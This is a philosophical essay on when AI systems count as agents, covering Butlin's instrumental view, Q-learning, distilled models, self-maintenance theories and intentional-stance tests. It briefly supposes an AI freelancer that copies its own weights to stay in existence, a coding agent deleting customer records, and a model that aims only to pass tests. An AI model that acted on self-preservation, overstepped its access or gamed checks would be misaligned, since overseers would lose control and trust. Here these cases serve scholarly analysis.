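The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to say when a learned response amounts to an action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. At first this state has no special link to pecking. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and comes to peck when its visual system is in that state. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because it meets three conditions:

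1. An internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns to do so partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

The third condition matters most, because if the bird's visual state had not been a reliable sign of red pellets, pecking in that state would seldom have been rewarded, and the link would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state comes to represent red pellets. In a sense, the bird thinks there is a pellet in front of it, and this thought helps explain why it pecks.

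A thermostat also has an internal state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer set up the link. Evolution set up a similar link in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Neither learned its response, so on Dretske's view neither acts. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much if evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. One reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He suggests that one could add that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, then grants Dretske the point so that he can concentrate on another part of the theory. This leaves the learning requirement thinly defended, although the whole view depends on it.

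### Why an image classifier has no goal

Butlin's own complaint is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It learned to do so by supervised learning from labelled pictures. After enough of them, one pattern of activity inside the network went with pandas, and that pattern led to the answer "panda". Training preserved the link because the pattern went with pandas. So AlexNet meets all three conditions, and on Dretske's theory it acts every time it labels a panda. (Dretske himself thought that artificial intelligence was impossible, on the grounds that nothing artificial is a product of learning.)

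Butlin thinks that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal. This is partly an appeal to intuition, and a follower of Dretske could reply that AlexNet is a very simple agent. Butlin's stronger argument concerns what AlexNet could learn. Its feedback is the right answer for each picture, and its own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. When a system learns a video game by reinforcement, the feedback shows only how the score changed, and each move affects what appears on the screen next. A move that earns nothing now may therefore be the only way to reach a part of the game where the system can score points.

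Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces it because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode, for instance by making later rewards available. His *instrumental view* is that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- At least some of what it does depends on the input it receives, and learning is part of the process that made this so.
- This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and the process works to increase a particular kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

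On this view, a system is an agent only if a single process meets both conditions, so that what the system learns is instrumental. AlexNet learns, but it isn't an agent because nothing it learns is instrumental. A robot that an engineer programs to run one particular maze makes each turn for the sake of later ones, but it isn't an agent either because it hasn't learned to do this.

### How credit passes backwards

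Butlin's main example is Q-learning, a method that DeepMind researchers combined with a deep neural network to play Atari games at a human level. The method keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward for the action just taken, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. The method then adjusts the old estimate by a fraction (the learning rate) of the error.

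Suppose a program starts in a room with a coin and a door. Taking the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going through the door earns 0 but leads to a second room, where opening a chest earns 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0.

The first time the program goes through the door, it earns no points, and its estimate for the chest in the next room is still 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, so the door's estimate stays at 0. The program then opens the chest, which produces an error of 10, and half of that error raises the chest's estimate to 5. On the second trip, the door's error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, and half of it raises the door's estimate to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never rise above 1, so from then on the program ranks the door above the coin, although going through the door has never earned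 a point.

| Trips through the door | Estimate for the door | Estimate for the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

With more trips, the door's estimate approaches 9 and the chest's approaches 10. The program needs to try things at random now and then. If it took the coin first, the coin's estimate would rise to 0.5, and a program that always chose the highest estimate would never find the chest.

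The learning is instrumental only because the discount factor, γ, is above 0. If γ were 0, the door's estimate would remain at 0 even after a thousand trips. The program would still learn by trial and error, but it would learn only which action brings the most immediate reward.

The trained program goes through the door because the door leads to the chest. This explains an action by something that comes after it, as Wright's formula explains kidneys by their filtering. Such an explanation is possible because past trips through the door led to the chest, just as past kidneys filtered. A system trained by supervised learning could learn the same move only if someone who already knew about the chest had labeled "door" as the right answer.

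Some reinforcement learning methods do not pass credit back step by step in this way. In R-Max, the system learns a table of which actions lead where, then looks several steps ahead before it chooses. In Monte Carlo control, the system keeps no such table and averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin counts both as sufficient for agency because an action's later effects influence whether the system repeats it. The coding model's training is closest to Monte Carlo control, because its reward comes at the end of a whole program and each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

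### Functions of parts and goals of whole systems

Training preserves the settings in AlexNet that help it recognise pandas, so those settings have a function, just as a heart does. But we can't use AlexNet's training to explain any of its answers by what that answer makes possible later. The program in the room with the coin also has settings with functions, but to explain why it uses the door, we have to mention what the whole program obtains over the episode, because it is the whole program that moves from room to room and collects rewards. For Butlin, a system has a goal when its training supports explanations of this kind, and in this sense all agents, and only agents, have goals.

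Butlin doesn't mean that the system has a goal in mind. In the first room, the Q-learning program compares two numbers and has no picture of the chest. Psychologists would probably call its behaviour a habit, since they keep "goal-directed" for animals that act on what they expect to happen. Butlin says he is using "goal" differently.

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions have a stronger kind of agency, and may reasonably be said to act for reasons. R-Max would act for reasons in this sense, but the program that compares two numbers would not.

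Other writers set the threshold for agency elsewhere. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires an agent to be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions, which would exclude simple Q-learning. Chai and Railton prefer to rate systems on seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning from feedback and autonomy. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room an agent that rates low on these capacities, provided that people keep its limits in mind. None of these views settles whether a system could deserve blame. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems but treats responsibility as a further question.

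Part of this disagreement is only about how to use the word "agent". Butlin's claim about explanation doesn't depend on that word. He claims that some kinds of training make a system act because of what its actions lead to, and that other kinds don't.

### Slot machines, route planners and frozen models

On the instrumental view, some systems that learn from outcomes are not agents. In a *bandit problem*, a system tries several slot machine levers with unknown odds and learns which pays best. Pulling a lever does not affect the choice the system faces next, so there is nothing instrumental to learn, and Butlin concludes that such systems are generally not agents. A website that tests two headlines on new visitors and keeps the one that gets more clicks would be a tool on this view, even though it learned by trial and error.

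On this view, planners are not agents either. A *planner* uses a model of the world that its programmer supplied, as a route planner uses a map. It chooses each turn for the sake of later ones, but it has learned nothing, and Butlin says it has little autonomy. This fits the common opinion that route planners are tools, but it is harder to defend when planners are compared with R-Max, which learns its model. Suppose one program explores a city and draws its own map, while another receives an identical map from an engineer. The two may then search for a route to the station in exactly the same way. The first is more independent of its makers, but it isn't clear that only the first has the goal of reaching the station.

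Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, and release it with fixed settings. Butlin prefers to define agents as things that perform actions, and to define actions by how they came about. On this definition, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after learning stops. If agents were instead defined as systems able to learn in the right way, a new system that still acted at random would already be an agent, and it would stop being one when engineers froze its settings.

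A theory based on present selection would treat frozen systems differently. The philosopher Cao describes a proposal that defines a trait's function as what it is now under selection pressure to do, rather than what selection favoured in the past. The coding model's function would then presumably depend on current pressures, such as customers' choices between rival models, and no longer on the tests it passed during training.

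Butlin's claim that language models are not agents covers only those that learned by predicting text. During training, such a model's guess about the next word does not change the text that follows. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so it would be useful to choose words for their effect on later inputs, but its training gave it no chance to learn this. Some translation programs compare whole candidate sentences before committing to one. Butlin denies that even this is agency, because they choose the most probable sentence rather than the one with the best effect on later inputs. He does think that a good predictor is a large step towards an agent, since a chatbot that could foresee a user's reply and evaluate where the conversation was heading could choose its remarks for their effects.

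The coding model also went through reinforcement learning. If that later training was sensitive to instrumental value, the model is an agent on Butlin's view, and it remains one when customers use it with its weights frozen.

### Mimics and distilled models

A policy pairs situations with actions, so anyone who knows a reinforcement learner's policy can turn it into a set of worked examples. The program with the coin needs only two examples, "door" in the first room and "chest" in the second. A new system that learns these two answers by supervised learning will behave the same way as the original. Some people conclude that reinforcement learning cannot be necessary for agency.

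Butlin replies that the mimic is not an agent. The door's usefulness helps explain what the mimic does, but only by explaining why "door" appears in the examples. The mimic's own training included no signal that the door leads anywhere.

Companies now produce such mimics on a large scale. Alongside its R1 model, DeepSeek released several smaller ones made by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. The developers gathered about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from a version of R1 that had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained existing open models to reproduce them. They did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models. Like R1, these models check their steps and abandon approaches that fail. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved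 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it directly by reinforcement learning.

On the instrumental view, R1 is plausibly an agent and its distilled copies are not, even when a copy notices a mistake and changes course just as R1 would. This conclusion is hard to accept, and other historical theories of function don't clearly support it. Millikan holds that functions pass to copies. R1 checks its steps because checking led to correct answers, and the smaller model has a copy of that habit, so the copied habit should also have the function of catching mistakes. Shea allows something similar for people who pick up a behaviour just by watching others. Cultural evolution may have stabilised the behaviour in their group, even though no feedback stabilised it in them.

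Butlin could agree that the copied habits have functions and still deny that the distilled model has a goal. The model's successive steps would then have the function of serving a later result, but the model as a whole would not have that result as a goal. It seems more natural to say that goals can be copied too. But Butlin has a good reason to resist this. Language models learn from text by people who were arguing, selling and asking for help. If imitating the products of goal-directed behaviour were enough to inherit the goals, ordinary text prediction would create agents too, and the contrast he began with would disappear.

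### Swampman and the importance of history

The mimic is a practical version of the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman puzzle. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces Swampman, an exact double of Davidson, who greets Davidson's friends and makes plans for the weekend. Since Swampman has never learned anything, the instrumental view implies that he is not yet an agent. Butlin accepts this, but to many people it seems to refute the view.

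Shea uses a pair of swamp monkeys, creatures formed by chance, to make it easier to believe a related consequence, that such creatures have no functions at first. One monkey grasps any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At the moment of the second monkey's creation, nothing makes the grape the thing it is supposed to get, so its reach is not yet a miss, even though it looks like one. After a while, the first monkey has eaten grapes, and its way of reaching has lasted partly for that reason, while nothing comparable is true of the second. A creature that learns therefore acquires functions soon after it leaves the swamp. A chance duplicate of a frozen AI model would not, because it cannot learn and Shea's provision for survival applies only to organisms.

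Millikan also replies that science groups things together when they are alike for a reason. People resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history, whereas Swampman resembles them by coincidence, so a theory of real minds needn't fit him. Even if this reply works for Swampman, it doesn't work for distilled models, which resemble R1 because DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers.

Richmond (2025) argues in *What really lives in the swamp* that this does not dispose of Swampman either. Biologists learn what makes a toad strike by showing it cardboard cut-outs that lack most features of real prey, and nobody rejects the experiments because the prey isn't real. Richmond proposes treating Swampman the same way, as a person with one feature removed. Suppose Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which of them it has. Richmond expects both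 teams to do equally well at explaining how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. If that is right, explanations of those abilities do not depend on the subject's evolutionary history.

Richmond's conclusion is about mental representation, but the same test applies easily to agency. If one team studied a frozen model that learned by reinforcement and another studied a perfect mimic of it, the two teams could predict their models' next outputs equally well. If the models also had identical settings, the teams would find the same mechanisms inside them.

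Shea replies that such studies show how a system produces its results, while its history shows why it has a mechanism suited to producing them. Butlin adds that defining action by what happens inside a system when it acts would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from the Atari player, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. Butlin's argument will persuade only people who already believe that the two differ in kind. Someone who wants to know what a model will do next may do better to ask which description best predicts its behaviour now.

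If two systems would behave alike in every possible situation, their histories cannot make one more dangerous than the other. History could still determine whether printing the expected answers is a malfunction. History is also useful evidence in practice, because nobody can test every situation and real mimics are imperfect. A distilled model learned what R1 did on a particular set of problems, and it may behave differently from R1 on a new kind of problem.

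The way a system learns also affects how it changes. Suppose somebody empties the chest and both programs keep learning. Each wasted trip lowers the Q-learner's estimate for the chest, and from the second wasted trip on, its estimate for the door falls too. Once the door's estimate drops below the coin's, the program goes back to taking the coin. The mimic keeps walking through the door until somebody gives it a new example. If engineers freeze both programs before the chest is emptied, both keep walking through the door.

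## The view that only self-maintaining systems are agents

Some philosophers and biologists think that a system can be an agent, with goals of its own, only if it must act in order to go on existing. A bacterium meets this condition, because it would starve if it kept swimming towards a place without sugar. A frozen program does not, because it comes to no harm if it keeps walking through the door to an empty chest.

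### Functions that keep an organism going

This view is closely related to an account of function that relies on what a part does for a living thing now, rather than on what its ancestors' parts did. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use a candle flame to introduce this account. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour and draws in fresh oxygen, so it sustains the burning that produces it. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of circle *closure*.

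Closure alone doesn't give a flame's parts functions. Its ingredients all contribute to its upkeep in the same way, by feeding a single flame, whereas an organism makes distinct parts that do different jobs. On this account, a type of part has a function when three things are true:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
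3. The system produces different parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It moves blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells, removes waste and helps keep the body's temperature steady. The body in turn builds the heart and keeps its muscle alive. Lungs and kidneys contribute in other ways. The heart's throbbing does nothing to maintain the body, so it isn't one of the heart's functions on this account either.

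Wright's formula now fits a single heart, because the heart's earlier beats help explain why it is still there. Swampman's heart would therefore have the function of pumping soon after the lightning struck, which Millikan denies. Mossio and colleagues see an advantage in tying functions to the present. They object that if functions depend only on past selection, we learn nothing about what a part does for the animal today by knowing its function.

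The coding model's *weights*, the numerical settings stored in a file, do not meet the first two conditions. Engineers produced them by running a training procedure, and the company's staff keep the power on and replace failing disks. Nothing the model writes repairs the file. Unlike a heart, which dies without blood, the weights would be unchanged if the company switched the model off for a year.

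Within the company as a whole, the model's work helps keep the model running, because customers pay for the programs it writes and the company spends some of that money on running it. Mossio and colleagues expect their account to cover artefacts, but they leave these for later work. If a company counts as a self-maintaining system, the model might have a function in it much as the heart has one in the body. But a heart isn't an agent, so having such a function wouldn't make the model one.

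### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) ask what a whole system needs to act. They compare definitions from robotics, AI and biology, and find that these share the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions for agency from this shared idea.

The first is *individuality*, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a cell does by making its membrane. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own boundary, because if every boundary needed an observer to draw it, a second observer would have to draw the boundary of the first, and so on without end.

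*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is the source of what it does. This is harder to define than it sounds. An agent need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we always find the source by measuring what influences what, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. The definition therefore requires only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

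dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment affect each other. In the third, p represents the conditions in Q that the system can change, such as whether the diver is standing on rock or falling through air. The change in p depends only on S because the diver's leg muscles cause it, whereas a gust of wind might cause the same change for somebody who falls.

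The last condition is *normativity*. What the system does must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. Barandiaran and colleagues use cases like these to show that an agent needs all three:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
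| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium's standard for what is good comes from its chemistry. It must take in sugar to keep making its own parts, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive in this way is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since a network of habits or of patterns in the brain might also maintain itself. They do not regard a system as an agent if it only optimises a function somebody else has fixed, and this is a fair description of a model in outcome-based training.

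It is less clear why needing something to survive should create a standard. A flame would go out if it stopped vaporising wax, but it sounds odd to say that it *ought* to vaporise wax. Mossio and colleagues accept that closure creates norms even in such simple systems. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that an agent must also be adaptive, meaning that it can improve its situation when conditions worsen, and *Defining Agency* includes a similar requirement. A bacterium can adapt by changing direction, but a flame can't move out of a draught. The requirement explains why a flame isn't an agent, but not why continuing to exist should count as success.

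### A language model running as an agent

To turn the coding model into what companies call an agent, developers put it inside a *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code that controls when the model is called and what happens to its outputs. When a user reports a bug, the scaffold passes the report to the model, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results, repeating this until the model outputs that the bug is fixed. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models, including models with added memory, tools and planning. They conclude that these models do not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity and only partly meet that of asymmetry.

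Proponents of this view find it hard to say what the AI system is. It could be the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, or the computers that run the network, which work the same way whatever they are running. A scaffold adds more candidates. A company can also run a thousand copies of the coding model, and nothing the copies do determines whether they are one system or a thousand. Some computer scientists infer from such cases that whether something is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues treat the need for someone else to draw the boundary as a reason to deny that the thing is an agent.

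The model comes closest to meeting the asymmetry condition. On its own, it only responds to prompts. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and a scaffold lets it leave notes for itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. They grant that with such aids a model can partly go beyond reacting. They could have granted more, since a coding agent that installs missing software has changed the conditions of its later work, much as the diver did by jumping. However, the full definition also requires that such changes help maintain the system that makes them, and fixing a customer's bug does nothing to maintain the coding agent.

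On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that developers set the standard a language model has to meet, and that the model isn't at risk of disintegrating if it fails. They add that language models don't notice their own mistakes unless somebody prompts them. This is out of date, since DeepSeek's R1 and many later models check their work and change their approach without being prompted to. But the first point doesn't depend on it, because a model that corrects its mistakes has no more at stake than one that doesn't.

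Training does threaten some of a system's habits, since ways of writing programs that keep failing the tests may disappear. On a theory like Garson's, the surviving ways have functions. But these habits don't form the kind of self-maintaining network that Barandiaran and colleagues allow for, because they don't keep one another going. They last because a separate program scores the results and adjusts the weights, and once training stops, they remain in the file whether or not anyone uses them.

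### Why reward is not enough

If this view is right, reward-based training cannot by itself turn a model into an agent. Longer episodes or a better learning method would make no difference. Training the model on a game in which its character can starve would not help either, because the engineers start another game when the character dies. Butlin's view classifies R1 and its distilled copies differently, but on this view none of them is an agent, and neither is a route planner.

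Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends this conclusion to every algorithm. Organisms make themselves, so they have a first goal, staying alive, that nobody gave them, whereas algorithms get their instructions, data and objectives from people. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or doesn't act at all, and that "artificial agents" only imitate agency. He also argues that engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, a separation organisms lack, and that organisms must cope with ill-defined problems and misleading information, while everything in an algorithm's world is already well defined.

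The last of these reasons has not held up well. Jaeger infers from it that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity or common sense, and that a purely formal construct contains no double meanings. But Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree that language models aren't agents, report that models have passed tests designed to require common sense and can explain jokes. Jaeger's argument about the source of a system's goals is stronger, because doing a task well doesn't show whether the goal is the system's own.

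The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein, in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), similarly attribute any apparent agency in a machine to its makers. They ask whether the AI or its creator would judge if the AI's actions had succeeded. A bacterium needs no judge because it dies if it fails to find food, whereas the coding model passes or fails only because somebody wrote the tests.

However, the problem can't be only that the coding model's norms come from outside. Bacteria didn't choose to need sugar, and people learn most of their standards from others. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an individual can take over a social norm, provided that success or failure then affects the individual. A surgeon learned the standards of surgery at medical school, but she may still lose sleep, confidence or her job over a botched operation. So the better argument against the coding model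 is that its failures don't harm it, not that its standards came from developers.

### Steering without self-maintenance

One objection is that a system can reliably bring about results without preserving itself. A heat-seeking missile destroys itself when it hits its target. A coding agent may spend hours working around obstacles to solve a problem, though this does not help it survive. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) offers a rival account of agency that focuses on hierarchical structure, control and goal-directedness. If this sort of control matters more than self-maintenance, an artificial system is much more likely to be an agent.

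Living things also do many things that don't help them survive. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and people climb dangerous mountains for fun. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or others of the same species, and treats human suicide as a special case. Barandiaran and Almendros say that people maintain more than their bodies. Someone who struggles to write a good philosophy paper is also maintaining an identity as a philosopher, which consists of habits, interests and plans that support one another.

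This answer explains the mountaineer but makes it harder to exclude machines. A future AI system with lasting memories and settled ways of working might also have an identity to maintain. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that present models don't have one, because processing a conversation doesn't change their weights. But engineers could build these systems differently.

A more direct reply is that the objection confuses operations with actions. Barandiaran and Almendros define an *operation* as a sequence of events that an observer can interpret as leading to some end, and an *action* as something the agent itself defines. They use *task* for what can be either, such as adding up a column of figures. They can therefore accept that a coding agent completes long and difficult tasks and still deny that it acts.

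The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "agent" less useful for predicting harm. A company whose coding agent deletes its customer records loses them whether the deletion counts as an action or an operation. Barandiaran and Almendros don't suggest otherwise, and they argue that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics overlook both the risks and the benefits of what the models can do.

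Some critics also doubt that biology needs a special concept of agency. *Biological agency*, a critique of recent work on organisms as agents, rejects the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain agency. This counts against the view that organisms have a power that ordinary biology cannot explain. It is a weaker objection to Barandiaran and colleagues, who try to explain agency by how a system's processes depend on one another.

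### A system that pays its own way

Suppose somebody gives a coding agent a bank account and no other support. It takes freelance programming jobs, rents computers with its earnings, and copies its weights to a new machine before a lease ends. When jobs become scarce, it moves to cheaper machines. If it runs out of money, the hosting provider deletes it.

This system nearly meets the formal definition of an agent in *Defining Agency*. That definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The freelancer can't work without a computer, can't rent a computer without money, and can't earn money without working. Its decisions about jobs and machines help keep this cycle going, and a series of bad decisions would end it.

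Soto and Sonnenschein would reply that an AI cannot maintain itself or make its own hardware. Animals also need outside help, since they depend on plants for food and oxygen, so needing help can't be what disqualifies an AI. But an animal turns its food into muscle and bone, whereas the AI freelancer doesn't make its own chips. Soto and Sonnenschein think this difference matters because, in living things, what a part does can't be separated from what it is made of. Jaeger likewise predicts that any true artificial general intelligence will come out of a biological laboratory.

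Other defenders of the view are less strict. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions don't include being alive. She expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever builds one, will function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that systems like today's language models could meet the most demanding requirements, such as having a living body, but they leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital agent. On this looser version of the view, the freelancer is at least a borderline agent.

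If the freelancer is an agent, it is one because it has to use its skill to stay in existence, not because outcome-based training gave it that skill. A copy in the company's data centre, with the same weights and the same history of rewards, would be equally skilled but would not be an agent, because its existence would not depend on using its skill. A developer could therefore turn a model into an agent without further training, by changing how it gets its computing power. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of agency in present models may be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms may adopt its users' norms but may also rebel against them.

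### Neither an agent nor an ordinary tool

Jaeger moves directly from the claim that algorithms aren't agents to the claim that they are "tools for real agents". The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone, since a cloud is neither an agent nor a tool. But the step is reasonable on the working definition of a tool, because if a model has no standard of its own, it seems that we can judge it only by the purposes of its makers and users.

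Barandiaran and Almendros prefer a third category for language models, which they call *interlocutor automata*. An automaton can carry out a long series of operations without supervision, but it cannot set its own norms. These automata are interlocutors because they converse with people and connect them to a huge store of human writing. Barandiaran and Almendros also describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. Further training keeps that output within limits that people can interpret and accept.

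Most of the people who wrote the model's training text were neither its makers nor its users. When the model drafts a complaint, it draws on methods that thousands of people used to seek refunds. So even if the purposes of makers and users are the only standard for judging the model, they don't fully explain why it writes as it does. That is a good reason to put the model in a separate category from a hammer, since the purposes of a hammer's makers and users explain nearly everything people need to know about it.

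The third category also reflects how these systems affect the people who use them. A notebook extends a person's memory, and an assistant carries out a request. Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models can be involved more intimately in what a person does, which they call *midtended* agency. For example, a model suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and she accepts them as what she meant before she has fully worked that out. Her intention forms partly in the exchange with the machine, so she hasn't simply used a tool for a purpose she already had. Tomczyk argues that even if a machine alone doesn't meet the three conditions, a person and a machine together can, because the person is alive.

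## The view that agency depends on how a system is best modelled

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move by assuming that it is trying to win and looking for the best move on the board. She doesn't need to know who wrote the program, how it learned or what keeps it running. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Some philosophers and AI researchers use this method to define agency. On their view, a system is an agent, whatever its origins, if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it pursues a goal.

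### Dennett's stances

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two others. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a thing's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means predicting its behaviour from what it was designed to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set hour without looking inside it.

Anyone can take any of these stances towards anything, but they don't all work equally well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would also have to explain why it falls in a curve, which Newton's laws already do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches on the heating when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays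 the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. For this network, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

People disagree about how much a successful prediction proves. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 summary of a strong position, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends the weaker claim that the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. The difference matters for the mimics that troubled Butlin's view, because the strong position implies that a perfect mimic of an agent is an agent, while the weaker claim allows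 that its history could still be evidence that it isn't one.

### Comparing an agent with a device

"Well enough" is vague, and Orseau and colleagues try to make it exact. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. An observer watches the system for a while and works out how probable its behaviour would be under each kind of description. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

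P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The observer doesn't know which goal an agent would have or how often it would make mistakes, so P(behaviour | agent) is an average over many goals and error rates. Likewise, P(behaviour | device) is an average over many rules.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, each move depends on the previous move and what is in the next square, which allows about a hundred trillion different rules. In the agent description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest path, with occasional mistakes. The scores below show how surprising each path is under the two descriptions, so a lower score means a better description.

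| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The scores are logarithms, so a small difference in score means a large difference in probability. The path to the magenta balloon is more than 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The slow trip to the blue balloon is also more probable for an agent, because a simple rule is unlikely to produce even a clumsy search for something hard to reach.

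The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. It scored 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device description fitted better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.30. They accept this dependence and describe the probability as subjective. But an observer who hasn't thought of a system's real goal may therefore mistake an agent for a device.

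The formula also shows why thousands of ordinary successes barely help an observer decide whether the coding model aims to write good software or to pass tests. Both descriptions make those successes about equally probable. The observer would learn much more from one task on which the two descriptions predict different programs.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

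Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is only 0.3. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the two chances swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will then start choosing left to end up on the right. A toy mouse that always rolls to the right would do as well as the real one on the original ice, but it would keep rolling to the right when the ice got worse.

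The same method can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose an experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer for many machines depends on whether we include the process that made them. The table shows this for a thermostat and for the program from the earlier example, which learned to walk past a coin and through a door to reach a chest.

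| What we count as the system | What changes | What the system does | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Still switches it on when the room is cold | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The heater now cools the room | The designers build a different thermostat | Yes |
| Frozen policy | The door now leads to an empty room | Still goes through the door | No |
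| Policy and its training process | The door now leads to an empty room | Training produces a policy that takes the coin | Yes |

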